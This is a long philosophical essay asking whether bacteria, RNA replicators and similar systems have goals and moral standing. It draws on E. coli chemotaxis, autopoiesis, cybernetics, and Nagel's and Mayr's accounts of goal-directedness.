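# Do bacteria and other self-replicating systems have goals that should count?

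## Replicators, living cells and two kinds of standing

*Escherichia coli* is a bacterium about two thousandths of a millimetre long that lives in the gut of humans and many other animals. In water with more sugar on one side, it tends to end up on that side. People who hear of this usually say either that the bacterium wants food or that its behaviour is only chemistry. On the chemical account, molecules bind to proteins on the cell's surface, reactions inside the cell change how its flagella (the filaments that propel it) rotate, and the cell drifts toward the sugar.

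Biologists and philosophers have long argued over which reaction is right. If a bacterium has goals, or if things can go well or badly for it, then perhaps people ought to take that into account when they act, as they do for a dog. Bacteria vastly outnumber animals, so even a small consideration for each could add up to a large one. But "having a goal" and "counting" can each mean several things, and it is easy to slip from one meaning to another without noticing.

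### Why the chemistry does not settle it

In a question to readers of Edge, a website for scientists and other thinkers, the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman wrote that people ascribe action even to bacteria that swim up a glucose gradient to get food. Yet a bacterium is just a physical system, he wrote, and "physics has no 'doings' only happenings".

The two reactions are compatible, however. *Teleological Explanations*, Zerella's short introduction to purposes in biology, gives the example of someone walking to the refrigerator to get food. A physiologist could in principle trace the whole walk through nerves and muscles without mentioning a goal. Nobody would conclude from this that the walker had no goal, and a psychologist who left it out would explain the walk badly. If a complete physical explanation ruled out goals, people would have none either, assuming they are physical systems.

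This shows only that a bacterium could have a goal. A river also has a complete physical explanation, and it reliably reaches the sea. Zerella treats talk of the river's goal as metaphor. On his account, given the rainfall and the terrain, the water followed a course that happened to end at an ocean. He notes that a real goal implies some state of affairs that would count as success. A bacterium that swims away from the sugar and starves seems to have failed, whereas a river that dries up in a desert has not failed at anything. A theory of goals has to explain whether that impression of the bacterium is more than a habit of speech.

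The biologist Francisco Varela argued in *Patterns of Life* (1997) that biologists cannot identify the relevant chemistry without considering the living cell. When they study a bacterium in a sucrose gradient, they look at how sucrose affects the membrane, how viscous the water is and how the flagella beat. They pick these out from countless physical facts about the water because they are relevant to how the bacterium feeds. The gradient would still exist without the cell, but the sucrose in it would not be food.

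That seems right. A substance is food for an organism if the organism's metabolism can use it, and this requires no mind. But being able to use something isn't enough for wanting it, since an engine can use petrol in a similar way. Varela would presumably answer that a cell keeps itself in existence by using sugar, while an engine doesn't do so by burning petrol. It remains an open question whether this difference is enough to give the cell a goal.

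Few biologists object to calling organisms goal-directed, meaning that organisms tend to reach or keep certain states from varied starting points and despite disturbance. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), biologists disagree about what this means. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell thinks that all living organisms are genuine causes of change, and he understands agency as acting for one's own reasons. James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist, says that the goal of a behaviour is just the aspect of fitness it serves. He thinks the claim that organisms devise their own goals can't be tested, except in creatures that can report on their mental states. Samir Okasha, a philosopher of biology, wants to distinguish real agents from things that merely act as if they were agents.

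These people disagree about what a system must have before it has a goal. Candidates include an ability to correct errors, a history of natural selection, an organisation that maintains itself, or merely an observer who predicts the system best by treating it as if it had goals. None of them disputes the biochemistry. The biologist Sonia Sultan, for example, defends the idea of biological agency but says it involves no conscious desire and results from natural physical processes.

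The usefulness of explaining behavior in terms of goals doesn't settle whether the goals are real. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, point out that such explanations can be shorter and require less computation than step-by-step ones, and that they can suggest hypotheses about how something works. These are good reasons for biologists to keep talking about goals, but they would be equally good if the goals were a convenient fiction.

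### Copying and self-maintenance

Bacteria reproduce, and each bacterium also maintains itself. Living things so often do both that people tend to treat the two as one, and the phrase "self-replicating system" encourages this.

A replicator is anything that causes new copies of itself to appear, such as a gene or a strand of RNA (a chain molecule related to DNA). The biologist Richard Dawkins introduced the term in 1976. His later definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) quotes, is looser: "anything in the universe of which copies are made". By that definition, a page in a photocopier is a replicator, although the machine does the copying. A strand of DNA on a glass slide can't copy itself either, because copying it takes elaborate molecular machinery.

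Dawkins denied that organisms are replicators, because sexual reproduction breaks up their genomes in every generation and they do not generally pass on changes in their own structure. Biologists have since found some exceptions to the second point. Because a bacterium does not reproduce sexually, Dawkins was willing to treat its entire genome as one replicator, but not the bacterium itself. Strictly, then, the bacterium's DNA is the replicator, and a dividing cell is one only in a loose sense.

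An autopoietic system (from the Greek for "self-producing") continually produces its own parts and boundary. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, Maturana and Varela (1980) set two conditions for such a system. Its components must, through their interactions, keep regenerating the network of processes that produced them, and they must mark the system off as a distinct unit in space. A cell meets both conditions because its metabolism makes the membrane that keeps the metabolism together. A car does not, because a factory makes its parts.

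This takes very little machinery, at least in simulation. Varela describes a computer model from 1974 in which substrate and catalyst particles move at random on a grid. Substrates near a catalyst turn into links, which join into chains that eventually decay. Sometimes a chain closes into a loop around a catalyst. Substrate can pass through the loop but the catalyst cannot, so new links build up inside. When a piece of the loop decays, these links can close the gap. The loop is therefore a boundary that repairs itself, but no step in the model makes a second loop.

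The philosopher Evan Thompson turned the definition into a checklist, which *Towards new concepts for a biological neuroscience of consciousness* reprints. It has three criteria: the system has a boundary, a network of reactions inside the boundary makes the system's components, and the boundary and network depend on each other. A bacterium meets all three. A virus has a boundary but no reaction network, and a section of DNA has neither. An autocatalytic set, a group of molecules that speed up one another's formation, has the network but no boundary.

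Replication and autopoiesis can each occur without the other. An RNA strand in a test tube gives rise to more strands like itself when supplied with a suitable enzyme and building blocks, but it has no body to maintain and does not repair itself if it breaks. A nerve cell in an adult brain will normally never divide again, yet it keeps replacing its proteins and membrane for decades.

Maturana and Varela treated replication as possible without autopoiesis. Varela later wrote that reproduction is "not intrinsic to the minimal logic of the living", because a unit must exist before it can reproduce. Sterile animals are also a problem for definitions of life based on reproduction. *Evolution, reproduction and definition of life* calls this the "mule's problem", after the usual example of an animal that cannot have offspring but is plainly alive.

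Kauffman separates the two less sharply. He tentatively proposed that a system acts on its own behalf if it can replicate and can also carry out a thermodynamic work cycle, roughly what an engine does when it takes in energy, does work and returns to its starting state. Read strictly, this excludes mules, which are usually sterile, although many of their cells can still divide and a mule seems to act on its own behalf as much as any other animal does.

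The distinction matters because the RNA strand is the stronger candidate for having goals if goals derive from copying, and the nerve cell is if they derive from self-maintenance. Neither definition mentions goals. Maturana and Varela concluded that living systems are "purposeless systems" and that purpose belongs to an observer's description of them. Varela later discussed what sugar means to a bacterium, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

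### Moral standing and moral weight

To have moral standing is to matter morally for one's own sake. ("Moral consideration" and "moral status" are near-synonyms in this literature.) Someone who smashes a parked car wrongs its owner, and the car matters only because the owner cares about it or needs it. A stray dog has no owner, and perhaps nobody loves it, but kicking it still seems wrong. Spelman, in *Theories of Moral Considerability*, uses the example to show what is at stake between rival accounts of who matters. Sentientism holds that only beings with experiences that feel good or bad have moral standing, while biocentrism extends it to every living thing.

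Moral weight is how much a being with moral standing counts against others when they conflict. Biocentrists need to distinguish weight from standing because critics object that their view seems to make it wrong to weed a flower bed. Biocentrists can reply, as Spelman notes, that plants deserve less consideration than humans, or a different kind. A similar exchange is bound to arise over bacteria. A ban on washing our hands would be absurd, but that may show only that one bacterium has almost no weight against a person's health, and even a tiny weight could still matter when the number of bacteria is very large.

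### Standing in optimisation theory

A second vocabulary for counting comes from the theory of optimisation and choice. An objective function is a rule that scores outcomes, and an optimiser is a system that tries to make the score as high as possible, or behaves so as to raise it. "Standing" has no single technical meaning there, but someone who says that a bacterium has standing in optimisation theory could mean either of two things:

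- (a) "Optimiser" is a correct description of the bacterium: there is some objective function, perhaps its rate of growth, that its behaviour tends to raise.
- (b) A decision-maker includes the bacterium's objective in what she herself optimises.

A little notation shows how far apart these are. Suppose that the decision-maker ranks each outcome x by a weighted sum,

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

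where uᵢ is the objective of system i and wᵢ is the weight that she gives it. Sense (a) is a claim about uᵢ, namely that this function fits what system i does. Sense (b) is the claim that wᵢ is greater than zero. However well uᵢ fits, the fit does not determine wᵢ.

A doctor choosing a dose of antibiotic might model the infecting bacteria as maximisers of growth. The model may be excellent, but she uses it to predict how well each dose will kill them, because her aim is the patient's recovery. Similarly, a chess player may be correct to treat a program as trying to win, but that alone gives the player no reason to help it win. Getting from (a) to (b) requires a further premise, for instance that it is good in itself when any goal succeeds, or that the system's goals reflect a welfare that matters.

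Economists discuss sense (b) under the name of standing. In cost-benefit analysis, which adds up the gains and losses from a policy, someone has to decide whose gains and losses to include. Boardman and colleagues (2022) report in *Standing in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that most government agencies give analysts only permissive or vague guidance on this. Zerbe (2018), in *The concept of standing in benefit-cost analysis*, lists both whose preferences count and which preferences count among the key issues, and asks whether criminal activity should count. A burglar is clearly an optimiser, but an analyst may still leave what he steals out of the benefits, so pursuing a goal capably is evidently not enough to make the gain count.

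Being an optimiser is not necessary for standing either. In *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, Whittington and MacRae (1986) distinguish several ways to give a person or entity standing. One can let them take part in the decision, count their preferences if they have meaningful ones, count their welfare if they cannot express preferences, or appoint someone to represent them. Their hard cases include future generations and nonhuman entities. People not yet born are not optimising anything, but a government can count their welfare today. A bacterium cannot take part in a decision, but the other options remain open in principle, and it matters whether one counts what the bacterium tends to bring about or what is good for it.

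Sense (b) also differs from moral standing. A government that leaves an enslaved population out of its calculations makes a moral mistake, because those people still have moral standing. A brewer may include the growth of yeast in his objective simply because he wants beer. Moral standing is one possible reason for including a being's objective or welfare, and it is the relevant reason if the question is whether a cell's goals *should* count for the cell's own sake.

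### Six test cases and two inferences

Any proposed account of goals or standing is easier to judge on a fixed set of cases, chosen so that a criterion that suits one will often give an implausible answer about another. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom from any starting point, and rolls back if nudged. A thermostat switches a heater on and off to keep a room near a temperature that somebody has set. A candle flame keeps itself burning by melting and vaporising the wax that feeds it, but *Living systems* observes that people do not say the flame consumes the wax because it seeks to preserve itself. A replicating RNA strand makes copies without maintaining a body. *E. coli* is the disputed case, while almost everyone accepts that a dog has both goals and moral standing.

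| Case | State it tends toward | Copies itself? | Produces its own parts and boundary? | Feels anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Rest at the lowest point | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | The set temperature | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | Steady burning | Can light another wick | Sustains itself, but builds no membrane | No |
| RNA strand | None for the single strand; its type may spread | Yes, with help | No | No |
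| *E. coli* | Richer surroundings, a working metabolism | Loosely, by dividing | Yes | Doubtful |
| Dog | Food, warmth, company and much else | Has pups, which are not copies | Yes | Yes |

An argument that bacteria count because they have goals needs two inferences. The first infers a goal from physical behaviour, for example that *E. coli* has the goal of getting sugar because it reliably ends up near sugar. A marble reliably ends up at the bottom of a bowl, so this inference needs some extra condition unless marbles have goals too. The second infers standing from the goal, concluding that it matters for its own sake whether *E. coli* succeeds and that a decision-maker should give its success some weight. Many people will say that a thermostat has the goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees, but hardly anyone thinks that they owe it anything, which is a difficulty for the second inference.

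The argument infers goals from behaviour and then standing from goals, so "goal" must mean the same thing in both steps. If a goal is little more than a state to which a system returns, the inference from behaviour is easy, but the inference to standing looks hopeless. If a goal requires desire or feeling, the inference to standing becomes much more plausible, but swimming toward sugar is weak evidence that a bacterium has one. The defender of bacteria needs a sense of "goal" that *E. coli* satisfies and the marble and the thermostat do not, and that gives someone else a reason to care whether the bacterium achieves its goal.

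## What bacteria and bare replicators do

*E. coli* swims in more or less random directions and turns a little less often while the sugar concentration is rising, which is enough to carry it slowly into water with more sugar. The phrase "swims toward sugar" is misleading because it suggests that the bacterium steers, which it can't do. Biologists understand this behaviour, called chemotaxis, about as well as they understand any behaviour, and every theory of goals has to be consistent with it.

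### Runs and tumbles

In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown published tracks of single bacteria, made with a microscope that automatically followed one cell as it swam. The cells alternated between smooth runs and abrupt changes of direction, now called tumbles. One track, reproduced in Lecuit's *Cellular Motility*, shows 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at about 21 micrometres a second. Runs lasted about a second on average, and short runs were the most common. The chance that a run would end in the next instant did not depend on how long it had already lasted. Tumbles lasted 0.14 seconds, according to Saragosti, Silberzan and Buguin (2012), in *Modeling E. coli Tumbles by Rotational Diffusion. Implications for Chemotaxis*.

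Taute, Gude and colleagues filmed 2,551 cells of the same strain and measured 0.64 seconds for runs and 0.19 for tumbles (*High-throughput 3D tracking of bacteria on a standard phase contrast microscope*, 2015). The figures evidently vary with the method and the growth conditions, but the pattern is the same.

When the flagella all turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a run. When some turn clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles. In a gradient of an attractant, a chemical that draws the bacteria, runs up the gradient last longer. Runs down it are no shorter than usual, which is why Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, called the bacterium an "optimist". His simulated cells drifted up the gradient at about 8% of their swimming speed. Saragosti and colleagues found that cells in a glucose gradient also tumbled more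 briefly after a run up the gradient, which accounted for over 30% of the drift.

A cell this small compares concentrations over time because it cannot usefully compare those at its two ends. Berg explains that a swimming cell always absorbs more molecules in front than behind, so comparing its ends would make every direction seem right. In *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, Macnab and Koshland (1972) suddenly moved *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, from one uniform concentration to another. A drop made the cells tumble and a rise made them swim more smoothly, although neither solution had a gradient. In a 1974 experiment that Berg describes, an enzyme slowly produced attractant throughout a solution of swimming *E. coli*. Runs in every direction grew longer, as runs toward food normally do, although no direction was better than any other.

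### From receptor to motor

A short chain of proteins connects the sugar outside to the motors:

1. Receptors in the membrane bind the attractant. This lowers the activity of CheA, an enzyme attached to them.
2. Active CheA puts phosphate groups on a small messenger protein, CheY.
3. CheY with a phosphate attached moves through the cell to the motors and makes clockwise rotation, and therefore a tumble, more likely.
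4. Another protein, CheZ, strips the phosphate off again, so the signal fades unless CheA renews it.

More attractant makes CheA less active, so less CheY is phosphorylated and the bacterium runs for longer. Mutants without CheZ keep a high level of phosphorylated CheY and tumble all the time.

With only these steps, a cell would respond to the amount of attractant, not to whether that amount is rising. A slower process lets the cell compare current and past levels. The enzyme CheR attaches methyl groups (small carbon-containing tags) to the receptors, which makes CheA more active, and the enzyme CheB removes them. Because the number of methyl groups lags behind the concentration outside, it serves as a record of the concentration a few seconds earlier.

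Experimenters have measured how far back the cell's record goes. They fixed a cell to glass by one flagellum, so that the motor spun the whole body, and gave it a very short pulse of attractant. Berg reports that the probability of counterclockwise rotation rose and returned to normal after about a second, then stayed below normal for about three more, and that the dip exactly cancelled the rise. In effect, the cell compares the last second with the three before it and responds to the difference. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) reports that mutants without CheR and CheB weight the last second much as normal cells do but don't compare it with the earlier three. After a small step in concentration, these mutants fail to adapt for up to 12 seconds.

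Berg playfully called the internal signal that sets a cell's chance of tumbling "happiness". In his simulation, the computer calculates this signal as a number from the last four seconds of concentrations, and the name is no evidence about whether a cell feels anything.

### Adaptation as integral feedback

If the level of attractant rises and then holds steady, *E. coli* tumbles less for a while and then returns to its old rate. Biologists call this perfect adaptation when the return is exact. People get used to a smell in a room in a similar way.

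Naama Barkai and Stanislas Leibler proposed an explanation in 1997. In a simple version of their model, CheR adds methyl groups at a constant rate r, while CheB removes them only from active receptors, at a rate proportional to the activity A. The average number of methyl groups per receptor, m, then changes as

dm/dt = r − bA = −b(A − A₀), where A₀ = r/b.

The difference e = A − A₀ is the error. Adding up the changes from time 0 to time t gives

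m(t) = m(0) − b ∫₀ᵗ e(s) ds,

so the methylation level is a running total of past errors. Engineers call this integral feedback, and *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* credits Yi and colleagues with showing that the cell's perfect adaptation results from it. The total stops changing only when the error is zero. Suppose that the attractant doubles. Activity falls below A₀, the error is negative, and m rises. Extra methyl groups raise the activity until it is back at A₀, whatever the new concentration.

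If the cell has more CheR, r is larger and the resting activity changes, but activity still returns exactly to its new resting level. Uri Alon and colleagues tested this in 1999 by varying the amounts of the proteins. The resting tumbling rate and the adaptation time changed a good deal, but the precision of adaptation did not.

This loop holds the activity of CheA constant. A cell in poor water adapts as fully as a cell in rich water, so the error doesn't measure the cell's distance from food or its shortage of food. A₀ is just the ratio of two reaction rates, so the cell doesn't need a separate record of it. Adaptation keeps the sensor able to respond to the next change. *Autonomous and Assisted Control for Synthetic Microbiology* reports that the responses follow relative changes, so a rise from 10 to 11 units has about the same effect as one from 100 to 110. If feedback makes getting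 food a goal of the cell, which is a question for the next section, the relevant loop must also include swimming, because longer runs in a good direction change what the receptors detect next.

The model is an idealisation. *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough for a living cell. *E. coli* is also unusually simple. Most bacteria have several versions of these proteins and more complex pathways, as Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011) note in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*.

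### What the cell detects, and how little

Julius Adler concluded in a 1969 paper, which Lecuit also reproduces, that the cell's receptors detect certain chemicals directly, whether or not the cell gets any energy from them. He put a thin tube of some chemical into a suspension of *E. coli* and counted the bacteria inside the tube an hour later. Mutants that lacked the three enzymes needed to use galactose, a sugar, still crowded into the galactose tube. Normal cells ignored glycerol, although they can live on it. In nature, though, the chemicals that attract the cell are mostly useful to it.

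The cell also uses very little information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A cell would need about one bit per run, or roughly one bit per second, to determine before each tumble whether the concentration is rising. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021) measured how CheA responded to small changes in attractant in hundreds of immobilised cells, and how much its activity fluctuated without any change. They combined these measurements with the tracks of swimming cells to calculate how much information reaches CheA. In shallow gradients it was about 0.01 bits per second, a hundredth of what the cell would need to distinguish a rise from a fall.

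They also derived how fast a cell could climb with a given rate of information I:

v/v₀ ≤ F √(ln 2 · I / 12D).

Here v is the drift speed up the gradient, v₀ is the swimming speed, D measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell off course, and F depends on how the cell runs and tumbles (about 0.53 for a typical cell). Because of the square root, a hundredfold cut in information reduces the maximum drift speed only tenfold. At 0.01 bits per second, the limit is about 6% of the swimming speed. Real cells reached about two thirds of the maximum drift speed possible with the information they had. The direction of a single run is hardly better than random, but the slight bias adds up over many runs.

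Molecules reach the receptors at random, which limits how much information a cell can gather. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) calculated that limit and found that the cells encode about a hundred times less information than it allows, because of noise in their own signalling. Contrary to the earlier picture, *E. coli* does not sense at the limit of what physics allows, though it makes good use of the poor data it has.

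### Anticipation by inheritance

The memory used in chemotaxis lasts a few seconds, but some microbes prepare for conditions that are hours away. Brunke and Hube (2014), in *Adaptive Prediction As a Strategy in Microbial Infections*, describe microbes that take up more iron while it is still plentiful. They benefit from doing so because their present surroundings usually signal that conditions will change.

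In 2008, Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues tested whether *E. coli* reacts only to present conditions. *The cognitive cell* explains that a bacterium swallowed by a mammal first warms to 37°C and later runs out of oxygen in the gut. If the cell reacted only to present conditions, warming alone should not have prepared it for the loss of oxygen. But warming changed its gene activity in much the same way as a loss of oxygen did. When the researchers grew the bacteria under conditions that broke the natural link between warmth and low oxygen, the descendants soon lost much of this response to warming.

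Amir Mitchell and colleagues reported a similar case in 2009. *E. coli* passing through the gut encounters the sugar lactose before maltose. They found that lactose switched on genes for using maltose, but maltose did not switch on the genes for using lactose. Strains repeatedly exposed to lactose without maltose lost the response. In yeast, a mild form of a stress that normally comes early in fermentation protected the cells against one that comes later. The one-way pattern matters because a general alarm reaction would work in both directions.

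Later evidence for anticipation is more mixed. Rai, Kim and Tagkopoulos (2022), in *Understanding the Formation and Mechanism of Anticipatory Responses in Escherichia coli*, studied seven carbon sources from different parts of the intestine and found that 67% of the gene-expression patterns matched what anticipation would predict.

None of these cells had to learn the sequence for itself. A bacterium that has never encountered maltose will still prepare for it, because ancestors with that wiring left more descendants. This can be called learning only if the lineage is the learner, since the individual cell inherits the result, as a newborn animal inherits a reflex. *A simple regulatory architecture allows learning the statistical structure* (Landmann, Holmes and Tikhonov, 2021) uses a mathematical model to show that a common kind of metabolic circuit could also pick up patterns in its surroundings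 within a cell's lifetime, but the model does not establish that real cells do this.

### Learning in one cell's lifetime

The best-known evidence that a single cell can learn comes from *Paramecium*, a pond organism that feeds on bacteria and is far larger and more complex than they are. In the early 1950s, the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture of paramecia for 15 seconds, coating it with bacteria on every third training trial. A 2021 review by Gershman, Balbi and colleagues, *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, reports that when she then tested the cells with a clean wire, more of them clung to it than before training, and more than in an untrained group. Cells trained with a bare wire showed no change, so familiarity with the wire alone did not cause the effect.

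Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that the training might have changed the water rather than the cells. Bacteria left near the wire would attract paramecia even if they had learned nothing. Gelber replied that she routinely stirred the culture between trials and that Jensen had used far higher concentrations of bacteria. Katz and Deterline then repeated her experiment and got the same result, but the response disappeared when they stirred the culture vigorously before a further test.

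Gershman and colleagues think Gelber was right. They suggest that stirring broke the association between wire and food, as happens when an experimenter gives a trained animal food at random times. A single stirring after the last training trial seems unlikely to do that. But the stirring test does not prove Jensen's explanation either, because Katz and Deterline did not check how else vigorous stirring affects paramecia. The biologist James McConnell pointed out that even a well-trained rat might fail to run its maze after being shaken hard.

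In a 1979 experiment, paramecia avoided a vibration after it had been paired with an electric shock, a design that avoided the problem of leftover food. *Reconsidering the evidence* reports that the effect disappeared when vibration and shock came at unrelated times, which counts against the explanation that shocks simply make a cell more reactive to everything. Yet *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* holds that the experiment did not rule out such explanations. De la Fuente, Bringas and colleagues (2019) reported conditioning in amoebae too, in *Evidence of conditioned behavior in amoebae*.

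The evidence for simpler changes is firmer. In 1906, the zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings described how *Stentor roeseli*, a trumpet-shaped single-celled organism, responds to repeated irritation. It bends away, then reverses the beating of its cilia (the hairs that drive water past it), then contracts, and finally detaches and leaves. Later researchers could not reproduce this with a different species, but a 2019 experiment with *S. roeseli* supported Jennings. The cell's response to the same stimulus changes, although the cell need not associate that stimulus with anything else.

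I would not bet against Gelber, but her paramecia tell us little about *E. coli*.

They and the other organisms in these experiments are eukaryotes, whose cells have a nucleus and are much larger than bacteria. The experiments described here show that *E. coli* has a memory of a few seconds and a set of inherited preparations, but neither amounts to learning an association within one lifetime.

### Evolution in a test tube

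The RNA strand has none of this machinery. In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues took RNA from Qβ, a virus that infects bacteria, and put it in a test tube with RNA building blocks and the enzyme that copies it. After letting it copy for a while, they moved a small sample to a fresh tube with the same ingredients, and they repeated this 74 times. Copying errors sometimes produced shorter strands. The enzyme finishes copying a short strand sooner, so short strands gradually took over.

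*Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* reports that the final RNA had lost all three of the virus's genes but kept the sequence that the enzyme recognises. A strand without that sequence would have left no copies. According to *Protein engineering*, the shortened RNA multiplied 15 times faster than its ancestor. *Viruses and Evolution* reports that the RNA shrank from 4,217 to 218 nucleotides (the units of the chain), but *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* gives 3,300 to 470 for one of Spiegelman's RNAs. Either way, more than 85% of the molecule was lost.

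In another series, the team added a little ethidium bromide, which hinders copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had three mutations and resisted ethidium bromide better than the original RNA.

This is natural selection with almost no behaviour. No strand shortened itself or did anything to get copied faster. The enzyme did the copying, as *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* points out. A strand that met ethidium bromide could not change course the way a bacterium does when sugar thins out. The population became resistant only because some strands happened to differ from others and left more copies. *E. coli* came to prepare for maltose through the same kind of selection, but each cell can also change its behaviour within about a second of a change in the surrounding water.

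## Goals as self-correcting behaviour

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), a short essay they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. It tries to define purposeful behaviour by looking only at what a thing does and what affects it, regardless of what the thing is made of.

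In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", meaning a final condition in which the thing stands in some definite relation to something else. A target-seeking torpedo is heading for such a condition, but the hands of a clock aren't, even though the clock's maker has a purpose. They admitted that this definition was vague and sharpened it with negative feedback, in which the gap between a thing's present state and its goal controls what it does next. If the torpedo points to the left of its target, the gap makes it turn right until the gap closes.

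In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow suggested that all purposeful behaviour needs signals from the goal at some point. Yet they also counted a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, although the strike is too fast for the snake to correct once it has begun. Feedback also does not guarantee success. A machine that chases a moving light may overshoot, swing back too far and miss by more each time. They compared this to the movements of patients with damage to the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. These patients' hands swing more and more as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

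Rosenblueth and colleagues class the amoeba as using feedback without prediction, since it follows a source without anticipating where the source will go. *E. coli* seems to belong in the same class, but it fits awkwardly because its integral feedback steadies the sensor inside the cell, not the direction in which the cell swims. If the cell corrects its course at all, it does so over many runs, through a feedback loop that includes the water outside.

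W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, extended the idea in the late 1940s by building a machine that corrected itself at two levels. His homeostat had four linked units, each with a needle that currents from the other units could push off centre. Ordinary feedback often brought the needles back. If a needle moved past a limit, a switch changed that unit's connections at random, and kept changing them until the machine settled. The machine could therefore reach a stable arrangement that Ashby had not chosen.

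The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite emphasised that a goal-directed behaviour can reach the same end from a variety of circumstances. Gerd Sommerhoff, in *Analytical Biology* (1950), considered what would have happened if circumstances had been different. For example, a gunner's aim matches the path of a bird, and would still have matched it if the bird had flown another way. A lucky shot might also hit the bird, but it doesn't meet this condition.

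### Nagel's three conditions

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel gave this approach its best-known form in 1961 and revised it in 1977. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, sets out the conditions that a system must meet to be directed toward a state G:

1. Plasticity: the system can reach G by different paths or from different starting positions.
2. Persistence: within limits, the system adjusts its behaviour when something inside or outside it threatens to prevent G.
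3. Independence, or "orthogonality": within limits, any value of one of the variables that govern the behaviour is compatible with any value of the others at the same moment.

Nagel's standard example was the water content of human blood, which stays at about 90%. After someone drinks or sweats, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it, and the level returns to normal.

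He needed independence because a marble in a bowl is plastic and persistent too. Suppose that the bowl is round with radius R, and that a marble of mass m sits a small distance x from the lowest point. The force that pulls it back is approximately

F = −mgx/R,

where g is the strength of gravity. Once x has a value, F has exactly one possible value, so the two are not independent. Nagel contrasted this with the Watt governor, a pair of spinning weighted arms that regulates a steam engine. Unhitch the governor from the engine, and the laws of nature allow any spread of the arms at any engine speed. The two match only because an engineer has connected them.

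The thermostat passes the test for the same reason as the governor. The room reaches the set temperature whether it starts cold or warm, and the thermostat corrects for heat lost through an open window. If someone cuts the wire, whether the heater is on no longer depends on the room's temperature.

The candle flame is harder to classify. It recovers from a light draught, but Nagel would probably have excluded it because ordinary physics ties the flame's heat to the rate at which wax vaporises, much as it ties force to displacement in the bowl. But the wick has to be in place to bring up the wax, and someone could argue that it connects heat and fuel as the governor connects arms and engine.

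A population of RNA strands can tend toward a particular length, although a single strand does not tend toward anything. Short strands took over in Spiegelman's test tubes, and they would presumably do so again if someone added a batch of long ones. But this tendency seems to fail the independence condition, because if the enzyme copies one kind of strand faster and nothing else differs, that kind's share has to grow.

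*E. coli* does much better. It drifts up a gradient from wherever it starts and recovers when the water knocks it off course. Mutants without CheZ tumble constantly, which shows that the laws of nature alone do not tie tumbling to concentration. The dog passes easily. When it finds a gate shut, for instance, it goes round through a gap in the hedge.

If the independence condition works, *E. coli* has a goal and the marble does not, which is most of what a defender of bacteria wants. But by the same condition, the thermostat also has a goal.

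### Mayr's evolved programmes

The biologist Ernst Mayr disagreed with Nagel about what makes a process goal-directed. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that, for Mayr, a goal-directed process has an end point and follows an evolved programme, chiefly instructions in DNA, that encodes this end point. Examples are a bacterium swimming to reach water with more oxygen and a salmon swimming to reach the stream where it hatched. Feedback makes such processes more precise, but Mayr denied that it makes them goal-directed. On his account, the marble is not goal-directed because it has no programme and merely obeys physical law. Because an evolved programme exists before the process starts, the account does not require a future goal to cause present behaviour.

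He allowed for learning by distinguishing closed programmes, which are fixed, from open ones, which experience can modify. He also limited goals to processes and activities, so a stag's antlers can have a function but not a goal.

Nagel objected that people judge a process to be goal-directed without ever seeing its programme, and that some programmed processes, such as the knee jerk, don't seem goal-directed. Suppes (2012), in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, says the knee jerk lacks the persistence that Nagel required. Nagel also thought that the difference between open and closed programmes was too obscure to apply in practice, and that Mayr's way of excluding automatic processes would exclude a clock, which Mayr wanted to include.

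The objection that people can't see the programme is weak. Okasha replies that how people recognise something is a separate question from what makes it the thing it is. People recognised water long before anyone knew about hydrogen and oxygen. The knee-jerk reflex is a better objection, because it suggests that an inherited mechanism can produce a response that has no goal.

Modern biology has raised a more serious problem for the idea that genes encode an organism's goals. Okasha argues that the genome reacts to its surroundings and is not a fixed store of instructions, since gene activity often depends on environmental triggers. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe an example from the biologist Michael Levin's flatworms. After researchers cut off a worm's head and tail and altered the electrical state of what was left, the worm grew a head at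 each end. When they cut it again, it regrew two heads, although its genes had not changed. If the genes encoded one head as the goal, the worm should have gone back to one.

It is hard to say where *E. coli* would encode the goal. Genes specify the receptors, the enzymes and the motor, and the cell drifts toward sugar because these parts work together in a gradient. A defender of Mayr could say that the genes encode the goal jointly, but then "programme" would mean little more than the inherited machinery that produces the behaviour, which the knee-jerk reflex also has.

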